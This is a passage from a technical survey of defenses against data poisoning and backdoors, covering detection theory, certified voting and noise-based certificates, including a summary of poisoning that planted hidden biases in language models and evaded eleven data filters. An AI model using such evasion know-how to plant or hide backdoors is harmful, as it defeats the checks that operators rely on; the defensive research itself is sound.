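A working backdoor must be strong at some k. The trigger has no effect on a network trained without poison, so g(0) is low. It works once all p poisoned examples are included, so g(p) is high, and g must rise somewhere in between. Khaddaj and colleagues add that a stronger natural feature would make a better backdoor than the attacker's, so there would be no reason for a defense to flag the attacker's instead. That is a reasonable way to define the problem, but an attacker's backdoor can work without being the strongest feature in the data.

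The defender has no list of features to measure, so the algorithm estimates feature strength with datamodels, which predict the margin on one example by adding up a weight for each example in the training subset. A feature's strength is roughly the average weight that its supporting examples have on one another, minus the average weight that the rest of the data has on them. The backdoor should be the group of p examples that most raise one another's margins.

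1. Train networks on random subsets of the data and fit the weights.
2. For several guesses at p, start from a random group of that size and swap examples in and out as long as the total improves. Repeat this 1,000 times for each guess.
3. Score each example by how often it ends up in the final groups, with more credit for small groups.
4. Delete the examples with the highest scores and train again.

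The accompanying theorem assumes that the backdoor is stronger than every other feature of equal support by at least δ, measured at the k that is typical of the random subsets. If the datamodels have a mean squared error of at most ε, the poisoned examples are the unique best group whenever

δ > 2pC · √ε · n^(1/4)

for a constant C. With 750 poisoned images among 50,000, the right side is about 22,000 times √ε, before the constant. If those 750 images raise the margin by 15 in total, each adds about 0.02, so √ε would have to be below one millionth. A linear approximation of network training is unlikely to be that precise. The theorem also assumes an exact search for the best group, which is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. The swapping procedure comes with no such proof.

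The method nevertheless did well in practice. Khaddaj and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 in eight settings, with poison making up between 1.5% and 10% of the data, and trained 100,000 networks for each. Without a defense, accuracy on test images with the trigger ranged from 11% to 76%. After the deletions, it was between 83% and 85% in every setting, while accuracy on clean images fell by about 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. The defense by Jin and colleagues did slightly better in six of the eight settings. But when correctly labeled poison made up 10% of the data, it reached only 71%, compared with 85% for Khaddaj and colleagues' method.

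The assumption failed at first in one setting, which had 2,500 mislabeled images. Each random half of the data contained about 1,250 of them, and the networks had already learned the trigger so thoroughly that one more example added nothing. The measured strength was close to zero, and the AUROC of the theoretical score was 0.61. With subsets of 30%, which held about 750 poisoned images, the AUROC rose to 0.99. The researchers could diagnose the problem because they knew which images were poisoned. A real defender would have to try several subset sizes without knowing which one had worked.

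### No detector works against every attack

Detecting whether a dataset contains any poison seems easier than finding the poisoned examples. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) treats detection as a statistical test. A fair coin flip determines whether all the examples come from the clean distribution or whether each comes from the attacker's distribution with probability η. The detector must identify which case produced the dataset, so a random guess is wrong half the time.

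The setup favors the defender in two ways. The detector is given the exact clean distribution, and the attacker's distribution must differ from it almost completely. The total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event, must be at least 1 − β. For β = 0.1%, some region of inputs therefore contains at least 99.9% of the poison and at most 0.1% of the clean data.

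A defender who also knew the attacker's distribution could find this region and count the examples in it. In a clean set of 50,000, at most about 50 examples would fall there, while poisoning 1% of the set would put about 500 there. Without that knowledge, the defender cannot locate the region. Pichler and colleagues prove that if there are infinitely many possible examples and β is above zero, no detector can guarantee an error below one half for all the allowed pairs of distributions.

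In their proof, the clean data are spread evenly over K possible examples. The attacker secretly draws a random list of βK of these and takes all the poison from it. Each poisoned example looks exactly like a clean one, so the only evidence of poisoning is that examples on the list may repeat more often than they would in clean data. A longer list makes such repeats rarer. With a dataset of 50,000 examples and a list of 125 billion, every detector has an error of at least 49% against some attacker of this kind.

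For β = 0.1%, such a list needs about 10^14 possible examples, and the pixels of a CIFAR-10 image can take about 10^7398 combinations of values. Pichler and colleagues calculate that a detector with a guaranteed error of 10% would need at least 10^3697 training examples for CIFAR-10. The minimum is a billion for Adult, a table of census records, and about ten for Iris, a small table of flower measurements. They also prove that detection is possible when there are few enough possible examples. With 50,000 training examples and 10% poison, their formula guarantees an error below 10% for up to 13 possible examples.

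The result applies even to a defender who can see the training data, because the theorem assumes the detector has that data. A defender who has only the trained model can do no better, since anyone with the data could train the model.

The theorem is weaker than it may sound because it covers only detectors that must work for every clean distribution, including one in which all pixel patterns are equally likely. Photographs are distributed very differently. The proof also does not require the poison to do any harm. Pichler and colleagues construct a harmful attack in two dimensions, but only against detectors that project the data onto one direction and compare the result with what clean data would give. An attacker who knows the direction can move the classifier's boundary while the projection looks normal. With about half of 150 examples poisoned, the test did not detect the attack.

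The condition that β is above zero also matters. If the clean distribution could never produce a poisoned example, a defender who knew that distribution would only have to look for examples it could not produce.

### A known list of patches

Manoj and Blum get a positive result by giving the defender the full list of possible patches. A patch cannot change an input's true label, so if "add a hat" is on the list, the defender knows that adding a hat never turns anything into a cat. The learner can then reject a connection between hats and cats, whether an attacker planted it or it arose by chance.

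The learner minimizes the worst-case loss, which is the share of training examples that the model mislabels with at least one patch on the list or with no patch. If the smallest achievable loss is low, the learner keeps the model; otherwise, it rejects the dataset as corrupt.

The true function has a worst-case loss of zero on clean data, so a high minimum must come from poison. In the spam example, a model with zero worst-case loss would have to label the watermarked version of every clean spam message "spam" but label every planted message "not spam". If the minimum is instead low, at 250 out of 50,000 examples, 500 of which are poisoned, then at most 250 of the 49,500 clean examples, or about 0.5%, have a patch that fools the model. Apart from sampling error, the same limit applies to new inputs. Unlike a bound on average error, this directly limits how often an attacker's trigger can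 work, even if the poisoned examples stay in the dataset.

For a sampling error of ε, the theorem requires on the order of (v + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples, where v is the VC dimension of the worst-case loss. For linear classifiers in d dimensions and patches that add a vector from a symmetric convex set, v is at most d + 1. Some other classes have a finite VC dimension but an infinite v, and the theorem gives no guarantee for them. Minimizing the worst-case loss can also take too much computation.

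Manoj and Blum tried this approach on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits. They poisoned varying fractions of the training data and trained classifiers to withstand small changes to the image. The worst-case training loss rose with the poisoned fraction, and classifiers with a low training loss also had a low worst-case loss on test images. This supports using the training loss to detect poisoning, at least for digits. They leave open how well it detects backdoors in deep learning more generally.

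### Filtering and robust learning are nearly the same problem

Manoj and Blum prove that, for a defender who knows the patches, training a learner that resists the poison without filtering is statistically about as hard as filtering out the poisoned examples, because a solution to either problem yields a solution to the other.

Suppose at most 1/3 of the training set is poisoned, and a filter keeps at least 90% of the clean examples. Clean examples then make up at least 64% of the remaining data, so a model's loss on them is at most about 1.6 times its loss on all the remaining data. The filter can leave some poison behind, as long as some function in the class still has a low worst-case loss on the remaining data. Minimizing that worst-case loss then gives a model that resists every patch on the list.

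Conversely, a robust model can act as a filter. It mislabels few clean examples, so the defender can delete every example whose label it contradicts and lose little clean data. Manoj and Blum's theorem covers poisoned fractions up to 1/6 and requires a learner that tolerates twice the fraction to be filtered. For example, filtering 500 poisoned images out of 50,000 requires a learner that could withstand 1,000. They attribute this factor of two to a limitation of their analysis.

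The equivalence applies to computing time only if the defender can minimize the worst-case loss efficiently. It also depends on the list of patches, so it does not show that the spectral filters are safe against an unknown trigger.

### Poison that survived eleven defenses

In language data, the defender may not be able to write such a list. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes poisoned fine-tuning data that gave language models a hidden bias toward a chosen person, religion or country. The examples looked harmless to the researchers. The attack survived eleven data-level defenses, although one of these was a control that deleted a random tenth of the examples.

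The stronger defenses included the spectral filter, SPECTRE, and a language model that judged the examples using a full description of the attack. That model and a search for unusual words each flagged less than 6% of the poisoned examples. Having another model reword every response weakened the attack's effect in many cases but did not reliably remove it. A classifier trained on real poisoned examples stopped the attack for one of four targets.

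The poisoning's success depended on the percentage of examples that were poisoned. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked about as well as one of 4,000 and 6,000, whereas Souly and colleagues had found that the number of poisoned examples mattered for their backdoors. Every example was poisoned in the main tests, and half were poisoned in a version with a trigger. Both shares are above the 1/3 in Manoj and Blum's theorem, and a filter that looks for a small unusual group is unlikely to work when the whole dataset is unusual.

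Audits of the finished models sometimes detected poisoning that the data filters had missed. When the researchers questioned the models directly, a judge reported something suspicious in every test of poisoned models whose behavior didn't need a trigger, but also in 30% of tests of an unpoisoned model. The audits did much worse when the behavior appeared only after a trigger. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining such audits with records of where the data came from.

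### What each assumption buys

Pichler and colleagues' impossibility result holds however large a trusted clean sample the defender has. Such a sample becomes useful once the defender can also narrow down the possible attacks. If a learner, given enough clean data, can tell clean datasets from poisoned ones for every remaining attack, then a detector with a large enough clean sample does almost as well as one that knows the attacker's distribution.

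Even a small sample of trusted data can help in practice. In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) repaired poisoned image models using trusted data equal to 1% of CIFAR-10 (500 images) and 2.5% of ImageNet. Their defenses mitigated every poisoning attack they tested and reduced accuracy by at most 2%. They also found that adding more poison made a backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect. These results are experimental, so a new attack could still succeed.

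A defender can use provenance records to justify a poison budget and to discard everything from a source that turns out to be dishonest, but the records do not show whether a particular example is poisoned.

| Assumption | What the defender gains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Every possible patch is on a known list | Proof of a safe classifier, or detection of a corrupt dataset | The attacker may use a patch that is not on the list |
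| The backdoor is the strongest feature | Proof that an exact search finds the poison, if the datamodels are accurate enough | The practical search has no guarantee |
| Some examples are known to be clean | Near-optimal detection for a learnable set of attacks | No guarantee against arbitrary attacks |
| The source of every example is known | A justified poison budget for error bounds and certificates | The poisoned examples remain unidentified |

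## Certifying predictions by splitting the data and voting

A defender who has justified a poison budget can split the data, train a separate model on each part, and let the models vote, without having to find the poison. The learner with the best known bound on targeted error does this, but its bound depends on the VC dimension. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, turned this into a certificate for individual predictions that works with neural networks and assumes nothing about how the data are distributed. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, call voting the most popular route to provable robustness against poisoning, including versions that train on random samples instead of fixed parts.

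### Deep Partition Aggregation, step by step

1. Calculate a number, called a hash, from the content of each training example, and use it to assign the example to one of k parts. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by k and take the remainder.
2. Train one model on each part.
3. Show a new input to all k models and return the label with the most votes. If two labels tie, return the one that comes first in a fixed order.

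The hash must depend only on the example itself, so that adding or deleting an example changes only one part. If the defender instead put the first 200 images in the first part, the next 200 in the second, and so on, an attacker who inserted one image at the start would shift every other image by one place and could change all the parts.

The unchanged parts must also produce unchanged models. Neural network training normally depends on the order of the examples and on random numbers, so Levine and Feizi sort the images within each part and fix the random seed.

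### From the vote gap to the radius

Suppose 250 models vote on the label for a photograph, with 120 votes for "truck", 80 for "car" and 50 for other labels. In the worst case, each image the attacker adds or deletes changes one vote from "truck" to "car", which narrows the gap by two votes.

In general, let the winner have n₁ votes and a rival n₂. After r additions or deletions, the winner still has at least n₁ − r votes and the rival has at most n₂ + r. The winner is safe from this rival if

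n₁ − r ≥ n₂ + r + t,

where t is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 if it would lose one. Solving for r gives a certified radius of

(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2, rounded down.

The defender calculates this for every rival and keeps the smallest value. In the example, the radius is 20 (0.04% of 50,000 images) if "truck" wins ties and 19 if "car" does.

A replacement can use up two units of this radius because it deletes one image and adds another, which the hash may send to a different part. A radius of 20 therefore covers 20 additions or 20 deletions, but only 10 arbitrary replacements. To withstand 20 arbitrary replacements, the winner would need a lead of 80 votes. Changing a label affects only one part if the hash ignores labels, as the sum of the pixels does, because the relabeled image stays in its part. The error bounds for nasty noise count replacements, so comparing these radii with them requires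 halving the radii first.

### What the certificate promises

The certificate holds even if the defender counts the votes on a poisoned training set, because the clean set is within the same distance of the poisoned one. Ghitu and Wicker (2026) state in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* that such guarantees do not assume clean training data.

The certified radius in the example is 20 or 19, depending on which class wins ties. Suppose the clean vote was 100 to 100, and the attacker used 20 images to move 20 votes from "car" to "truck", producing the 120 to 80 vote. If "truck" wins ties, clean training would also have returned "truck", so the radius of 20 is correct. If "car" wins ties, the attack changed the answer, but the radius is then only 19 and does not cover an attack with 20 images.

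Poison can reduce the radius even when it does not change the answer. An attacker with 20 images can lower the radius by 20, so a prediction needs a radius of 40 on clean data to be sure of keeping a radius of 20 after the attack. Researchers usually measure certified accuracy with clean training sets, so a defender whose data are poisoned may certify fewer predictions than the published figures suggest.

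If an input contains a trigger, the certificate guarantees only that the model gives it the same label as it would have after clean training. This stops the backdoor if the trigger has no effect on cleanly trained models, a condition that *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states explicitly. It does not help if the trigger is an added tennis ball that fools ordinary ImageNet classifiers, because cleanly trained models would give the same wrong answer. The defender must also count the votes on the triggered input, because a wide vote gap on the original photograph does not certify the version with the trigger.

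### Certified accuracy and the number of parts

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) reports the following results for Deep Partition Aggregation. MNIST has 60,000 training images. GTSRB has 39,209 photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The last two columns count additions and deletions.

| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified accuracy, smaller budget | Certified accuracy, larger budget |
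|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 76.9% | 95.8% | 92.1% at 100 | 61.8% at 400 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.2% | 70.2% | 46.4% at 10 | 19.4% at 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.8% | 44.3% at 10 | 34.0% at 20 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 74.5% | 88.8% | 74.2% at 10 | 14.3% at 24 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 34.7% | 55.6% | 38.2% at 10 | 17.2% at 25 |

Even a unanimous vote has a radius of at most k/2, so defending against a larger budget requires more parts, each with fewer examples. On CIFAR-10, 50 parts are slightly better against 10 added images, and 250 parts are much better against 20. On GTSRB, Levine and Feizi found that going from 50 parts to 100, which leaves each model with about nine images per class, reduced the median radius from 20 to 4. MNIST's handwritten digits are easier to learn, and a model trained on 50 images reaches 77% accuracy, so much larger radii are possible.

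In practice, the defender cannot certify predictions on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who can poison 500 training images. The defender would need to split the data into at least 1,000 parts, with at most 50 images in each, and nearly every model would have to agree. When Levine and Feizi trained 1,000 such models, the models had an average accuracy of only 23%, and their vote was right 44.5% of the time.

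Splitting the data and voting lowers accuracy even if nobody attacks. Networks trained on most of CIFAR-10 in the tests of the spectral filter classified more than 92% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 70% for the vote of 50 models. Training is fairly quick because each model uses only a small part of the data. Based on the times Levine and Feizi give, training 50 models takes about 75 minutes on one graphics processor, and training 250 takes about two and a half hours. But every prediction requires running every model. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) notes that the defender may also have to store thousands of models and may need thousands of times more data than for a single classifier.

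Certified accuracy can also underestimate average accuracy under attack, because it assumes the attacker can spend the whole budget separately on each test input. If an attacker can overturn either of two correct predictions but not both, certified accuracy on the two is 0%, even though at least one always stays correct. Wang and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into 50 parts and considered an attacker who could add or delete one image. They certified 67.9% of predictions individually and proved that at least 68.8% would be correct under any one attack. They also had an exact method for larger budgets, but it takes too much computation to be practical.

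### When the attacker can change only labels

If the defender trusts the images and doubts only the labels, each model can learn from all the images but use only the labels in its own part, so a flipped label still affects only one vote. Levine and Feizi first train a network to extract features from the unlabeled images, then train a simple classifier on these features for each part. They sort the images and assign them to the parts in turn, which makes the parts equal in size.

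The gain is large. With CIFAR-10 split into 1,000 parts, the vote is 89.0% accurate, and at least half the test images have a certified radius of at least 392 label flips. With GTSRB split into 400 parts, accuracy is 95.8% and the median certified radius is 176 label flips.

In the most extreme test, Levine and Feizi separated the digits 1 and 7 and gave each of the 13,007 training images its own part. They first sorted the images into two clusters without using labels. They then used the labels only to decide which cluster contained the 1s, with one vote per image. They certified every correct prediction, or 95.5% of the test set, against 5,952 flipped labels, almost 46% of the total.

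None of these radii covers even one added or altered image, because such an image could change the shared features and therefore every vote. The certificates are also conservative, since they assume that one flipped label is enough to change a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the defender calculates how many flips each model can withstand, splitting the data into 10 parts can give a larger median radius than splitting it into 1,000.

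### Overlapping parts and a second round of voting

The radius formula assumes that every example the attacker touches belongs to a part whose model voted for the winner. With separate parts, the attacker can nearly always arrange this. Wang and colleagues' *Finite Aggregation* makes it harder. It cuts the data into kd small pieces and copies each piece into d of kd overlapping training sets, so each model still trains on about 1/k of the data. Each example then affects d of the kd models, and those d models rarely all agree.

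Suppose d is 16, and of the 16 models that use a certain piece, 8 vote "truck", 5 vote "car" and 3 vote for something else. The attacker gains nothing from the 5 that already vote "car", and changing the 3 others narrows the gap by only one vote each. Measured in units of d votes, the example narrows the gap by at most

1 + 8/16 − 5/16 = 1.19

instead of 2. The defender adds up the r largest such values over all pieces and checks whether the total is smaller than the gap.

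With k = 250 and d = 16, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 against 20 added or deleted images rises from 34.0% to 37.6%, and accuracy on clean data hardly changes. The largest gains are 3.1 percentage points on MNIST, 3.9 on CIFAR-10 and 4.8 on GTSRB. The defender has to train and run d times as many models, or 4,000 instead of 250 when k = 250 and d = 16.

*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round of voting that also uses the models that voted for neither of the top two labels. The first round selects the two labels with the most votes. Since a neural network gives every label a score, every model can then vote for whichever of the two it scores higher. In the vote of 120 to 80, suppose 35 of the other 50 models score "truck" above "car". The second round ends 155 to 95, and the attacker has to change about 30 votes instead of 20 to reverse the result.

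The attacker also has new options. They can eliminate "truck" in the first round by raising two other labels above it, or take votes away from "car" so that a third label reaches the second round and wins. Rezaei and colleagues therefore calculate how many changes each attack needs and certify the smallest number.

Adding the second round to Finite Aggregation raised certified accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on MNIST, 4.7 on CIFAR-10 and 3.5 on GTSRB. In some cases, a run-off between models trained on separate parts of the data did better than Finite Aggregation while using about one thirty-second of the training compute. Accuracy without an attack may drop slightly.

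### Data that do not split well

A graph, such as a set of research papers linked by citations, is harder to divide than a set of images. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) consider attackers who change the labels of some nodes or add and remove links. On Cora-ML, a citation network with seven classes, splitting the labels into 281 parts leaves an average of four labels per part, so most models are trained with no labels from some of the classes. Even with 80 parts, accuracy is about 40%, compared with 79% for one network trained on all the data.

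Splitting the links into more than 50 parts causes a different problem, because the papers in each part then have almost no connections left. The resulting models work no better than models that ignore links altogether, which are already immune to changes in the links.

Gosch and colleagues fill the gaps with synthetic data. Within each part, they spread the known labels to neighboring papers, add a first model's most confident label predictions, and reconnect the graph with predicted links. The certificate remains valid because each part's synthetic labels and links depend only on that part and on data that the attacker cannot change. The synthetic data substantially improved the certificates on several benchmarks, but the ceiling of k/2 remains.

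### The lethal dose conjecture

These certificates would grow if the models could learn from fewer examples, because the defender could then make more parts. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose that the number of examples a task requires limits every defense, not just voting. Fix one test input, and let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner gets that input right with, say, 90% probability. According to the conjecture, whatever learner the defender applies to N examples, an attacker who knows the clean distribution can reduce it to guessing on that input with an average of on the order of

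N/n

insertions and deletions. The conjecture excludes learners that ignore the data, such as one that always answers "truck".

Wang and colleagues prove this relationship for two simple tasks. In one, the learner can already sort inputs perfectly into k groups and only has to learn each group's label. This takes on the order of k examples, and poisoning a share of order 1/k of the training data defeats the learner. In the other, the learner must memorize unrelated labels for m inputs, and the same bounds hold with m in place of k. The earlier bound on targeted error fits the same pattern. Learning a class of VC dimension d to a fixed accuracy takes on the order of d examples, and for the hardest sources an attacker must poison a share of order 1/d to destroy that accuracy.

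Their more general argument compares two possible data sources for which the correct answers on the test input differ. If the total variation distance between the sources is δ, a learner needs at least on the order of 1/δ examples to tell them apart, while an attacker can disguise one as the other by changing a share δ of the data. For δ = 0.1%, the learner needs at least about 1,000 examples, and the attacker needs to change about 50 out of 50,000. Their proof for classes with Gaussian inputs also combines a lower bound on the number of examples the learner needs with an upper bound on the number the attacker needs to change.

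This supports the conjecture but does not prove it, because the learner may need far more than the minimum, as happens with noisy labels. Suppose every example shows the camper van, and honest labelers call it a truck 51% of the time. A learner needs about 4,000 labels to identify the majority label with 90% confidence, so for 50,000 examples N/n is about 12. But "truck" leads by about 1,000 among 50,000 labels, so an attacker needs hundreds of changes to reverse the majority even half the time. The gap between N/n and the number of changes needed grows without limit as the share of "truck" labels approaches 50%. The conjecture can therefore hold only for tasks with fairly consistent labels, unless the hidden constant depends on the noise.

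Where it does hold, Deep Partition Aggregation is close to the best possible defense. If the parts contain n examples each, and the two leading labels receive shares p₁ and p₂ of the votes, the radius is about

(p₁ − p₂) · N/(2n).

For the vote of 120 to 80, this is (0.48 − 0.32) × 50,000/400 = 20. If the learner needed half as much data, the defender could split the data into twice as many parts, which would double the radius.

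Wang and colleagues tested this by adding automatically altered copies of the images to the training data, a technique called data augmentation. The models then needed only half as much original data to reach the same accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a quarter to a third as much on GTSRB. With the data split into correspondingly more parts, the vote tolerated attacks roughly twice as large on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as large on GTSRB, at similar certified accuracy. This gain follows from the formula for the radius whether or not the conjecture is true, so it does not rule out a better defense.

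A comparison with nearest-neighbor methods tests the conjecture more directly. In published results, these methods tolerated much more poison than Deep Partition Aggregation when the defender could accept low accuracy. Wang and colleagues obtained similar certificates by voting among nearest-neighbor models that used the same distance measure. The nearest-neighbor methods' advantage had come from a learner that needed less data, as the conjecture predicts.

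The conjecture concerns one test input at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) warns that it can overestimate how much an attack can reduce overall accuracy, because the poison that causes one test input to be misclassified may have no effect on another.

### Voting on text

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. If the attacker can change the third token, a certificate for the tenth no longer holds, because the models would be voting on how to continue a different text. The defender can instead certify the tokens in order. If the poison budget is within the radius of every token so far, the text so far is unchanged, and the votes on the next token are valid. The radius for the whole passage is then the smallest radius of any of its tokens.

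Ghitu and Wicker call this property stability and argue that it is often stricter than necessary. An answer about cleaning a kitchen can harmlessly begin with "To" instead of "You", but it must not recommend mixing bleach with ammonia. They use the term validity for a guarantee against specified harmful output, which can hold against much more poison. Suppose 250 models vote on the next token, and four candidates receive 120, 80, 40 and 10 votes. Changing 20 votes would tie the top two. To make the last candidate win, the attacker has to take votes from both leaders, and it takes 60 changes just to tie all three at 70 votes. Their algorithm, Targeted Partition Aggregation, calculates the number of changes needed for any chosen token.

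For models that call software tools, Ghitu and Wicker certified validity against attackers who modify up to 0.5% of the training data. For models trained on human preferences, they certified stability over eight tokens. In experiments, splitting and voting also lowered the success rate of practical backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%, but this reduction is not guaranteed.

The main drawback is the added computation and delay when the model is in use, since every voter has to process the text for every token. Fine-tuning only part of each model reduces the delay but weakens the certificates. The certificates also do not cover a backdoor in a pretrained model that all the voters share, because it can affect every vote and cannot be detected from the size of the vote gap.

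## Certifying predictions by random sampling and added noise

Deep Partition Aggregation assigns every training example to exactly one model. A defender can instead train each model on a small random sample of the data, so that most models are probably trained on no poisoned examples. This method is called bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, and Leo Breiman introduced it in 1996 to make predictions more accurate. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) proved in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* that bagging also gives a certificate.

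### How often a sample misses the poison

The defender draws k examples at random, with replacement, from the n in the training set and trains a model on them. They repeat this with new samples and count each model's prediction as a vote. A label's vote share is the probability that a model trained on a random sample predicts that label.

Suppose the attacker has replaced r of the n examples. Each draw misses them with probability 1 − r/n, so the whole sample misses them with probability

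(1 − r/n)^k.

For 50,000 images, samples of k = 500 and r = 10 replaced images, the probability that a sample contains no replaced image is 0.9998^500, or about 0.905. The other 9.5% of samples contain at least one. In the worst case, every model trained on those samples switches from the winning label to the runner-up. The winner then loses 0.095 of the vote and the runner-up gains as much, so the prediction is safe if the gap between them was more than 0.19.

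With 500 replaced images, only 0.7% of the samples would be clean, so no gap would be large enough. Samples of 50 images would lower the required gap to 0.79, but the models would have much less to learn from. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, larger samples raised accuracy without an attack but made certified accuracy fall faster as the poison budget grew.

Jia and colleagues prove that this bound for replacements is the best possible using only the vote shares. For any larger r, there is some learner with the same vote shares, and some set of r replacements, for which the prediction changes or ends in a tie. Their theorem improves on the simple bound for weaker attackers. An attacker who only inserts images cannot choose which labels lose votes, because the new images reduce every label's vote share by the same proportion, so a gap of (1 + r/n)^k − 1, or 0.105 in the example, is enough.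 For an attacker who only deletes images, the required gap is 0.095. An attacker who can insert, delete and replace images is no more dangerous than one who can only replace them.

Better features increase the certified radius because each model can learn from fewer examples. *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2022) tested this on STL10, which has 5,000 labeled training images. With networks trained from scratch, bagging was 55.9% accurate, and correct predictions had an average certified radius of 2.8 images. Using simple classifiers on features from CLIP, an image model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures, raised accuracy to 97.9% and the average radius to 68.8. These certificates assume that CLIP itself is clean.

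### The cost of estimating the vote

There are 50,000^500 possible samples, so the defender must estimate the vote shares from a limited number of trained models. To allow for sampling error, they use a lower bound on the winner's share and an upper bound on the runner-up's. Jia and colleagues accept a 0.1% probability that at least one certificate in a test set is wrong. With 10,000 test images and ten labels, each bound can therefore have at most a one in 100 million chance of being wrong.

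This makes the bounds loose. Suppose 600 of 1,000 models vote "truck" and 300 vote "car". If these were the exact vote shares, the gap of 0.30 would certify the prediction against 16 replacements with k = 500. But the lower bound for "truck" is about 0.51 and the upper bound for "car" is about 0.39, which certify it against only 6. With 10,000 models and the same proportions, the prediction is certified against 13. If the two bounds overlap, the defender has to abstain.

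The calculation also assumes that the attacker cannot predict the draws. With 1,000 models and k = 500, an image appears in ten samples on average, but a few images appear in more than 20. An attacker who knew the draws could poison the ten most frequent images and affect over 200 models, instead of the roughly 95 that the certificate allows for. The defender should therefore draw the samples after the data are fixed and keep the random seed secret until then.

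In *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) limit how many models any one example can affect. Their method, hash bagging, chooses the samples with a deterministic hash instead of random draws. They also calculate how many predictions an attacker can change at once.

### Adding noise to labels and features

The defender can also keep every example and add noise. This adapts randomized smoothing, which protects a trained classifier against small changes to its input by taking a vote over its predictions on many noisy copies of that input. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues applied it to training labels in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020). For each model, the defender flips each label with a fixed probability and trains on the result.

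Suppose there are two labels, each training label is flipped with probability 30%, and 99% of the models vote "truck". If the attacker changes one training label, the probability that the attacker's label appears in a noisy copy rises from 30% to 70%. No noisy copy can become more than 70/30 = 2.33 times as likely as before, so the share of votes against "truck" can rise from 1% to at most 2.33%. After r changes the limit is 2.33^r percent. This is about 30% for four changes and 69% for five, so the prediction is guaranteed to stay the same for up to four changes.

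This simple argument is too pessimistic, because only noisy copies in which all r changed labels come out in the attacker's favor become 2.33^r times as likely. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the best test for telling two distributions apart, gives the exact worst case. In this example, it raises the radius from four changes to seven.

*RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2023) adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the features of every training example. It certifies a prediction against changes to the data up to a total distance, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. When one of two labels gets 99% of the vote, that distance is 2.33σ. If an attacker moves 500 images by a distance of 1 each, the total is √500, or about 22.4, so σ would have to be at least 9.6. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so that much noise would make the images unrecognizable.

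Bagging reduces the amount of noise needed. If 500 of the 50,000 images are poisoned, a random sample of 500 contains five of them on average, and the noise has to mask the effect of only those five. *BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) combines the two methods by drawing a sample for each model and then randomly changing some of the sample's feature values and labels. Its certificate holds if the attacker alters no more than a set number of features in each poisoned example, by any amount.

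Adding noise to the test input extends the guarantee to small triggers. Each model classifies its own noisy copy of the input, so a small change to the original has little effect on the vote. The certificate then guarantees that the poisoned models give the triggered input the same label that clean models would give the input without the trigger. Unlike the certificate from splitting and voting, it also covers triggers that change clean models' predictions, but only up to a stated size. A faint watermark can be small enough, but a tennis ball that changes thousands of pixel values is probably too large.

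### Four limits on the attacker

Each of these methods came with its own proof for one kind of noise and one kind of attacker. Rose and Oprea replace the separate proofs with a single framework, in which the defender sets four limits on the attacker:

- how many training examples the attacker alters,
- how far the features of each altered example may move,
- whether the labels may change, and
- how far the test input may move.

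The attacker may alter examples but not add or delete them.

The certificate uses f-divergences, which measure how much two probability distributions differ. For distributions P and Q, an f-divergence is the average of f(P/Q) over Q, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Total variation distance is one example. The defender calculates an upper limit τ on the divergence between the distributions of noisy samples before and after any permitted attack, then finds the least favorable vote shares whose divergence from the observed ones is at most τ. If the winner still leads, the defender certifies the prediction. With total variation, this requires a gap of more than 2τ between the vote shares of the winner and the runner-up.

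Suppose the defender uses bagging with Gaussian noise, and the attacker may move each of r images by a distance of at most a without changing its label. Then

τ = Σ P(s) · D(a√s/σ), where D(x) = 2Φ(x/2) − 1.

The sum runs over s, the number of altered images in a sample, and P(s) is the binomial probability of drawing s of them. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below x. If a is much larger than σ, D is close to 1 for every sample that contains an altered image, and the formula becomes the simple bagging bound.

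The gain is large when a is small. For k = 500 and a = σ/4, the gap required for ten altered images drops from 0.19 to about 0.02. For 500 altered images, the required gap is 0.43, whereas plain bagging cannot certify any prediction against that many. To also cover a trigger of size t, the defender replaces a√s with √(a²s + t²). With t = σ/4, the required gap for 500 images rises to 0.47.

But these changes are very small. For σ = 0.5, the limit a is 0.125, which lets the attacker change one color value in an image by an eighth of its range and nothing else. The watermark attack on the spam filter also relies on false labels, which this calculation doesn't cover. The framework can cover changed labels if the defender also adds noise to the labels.

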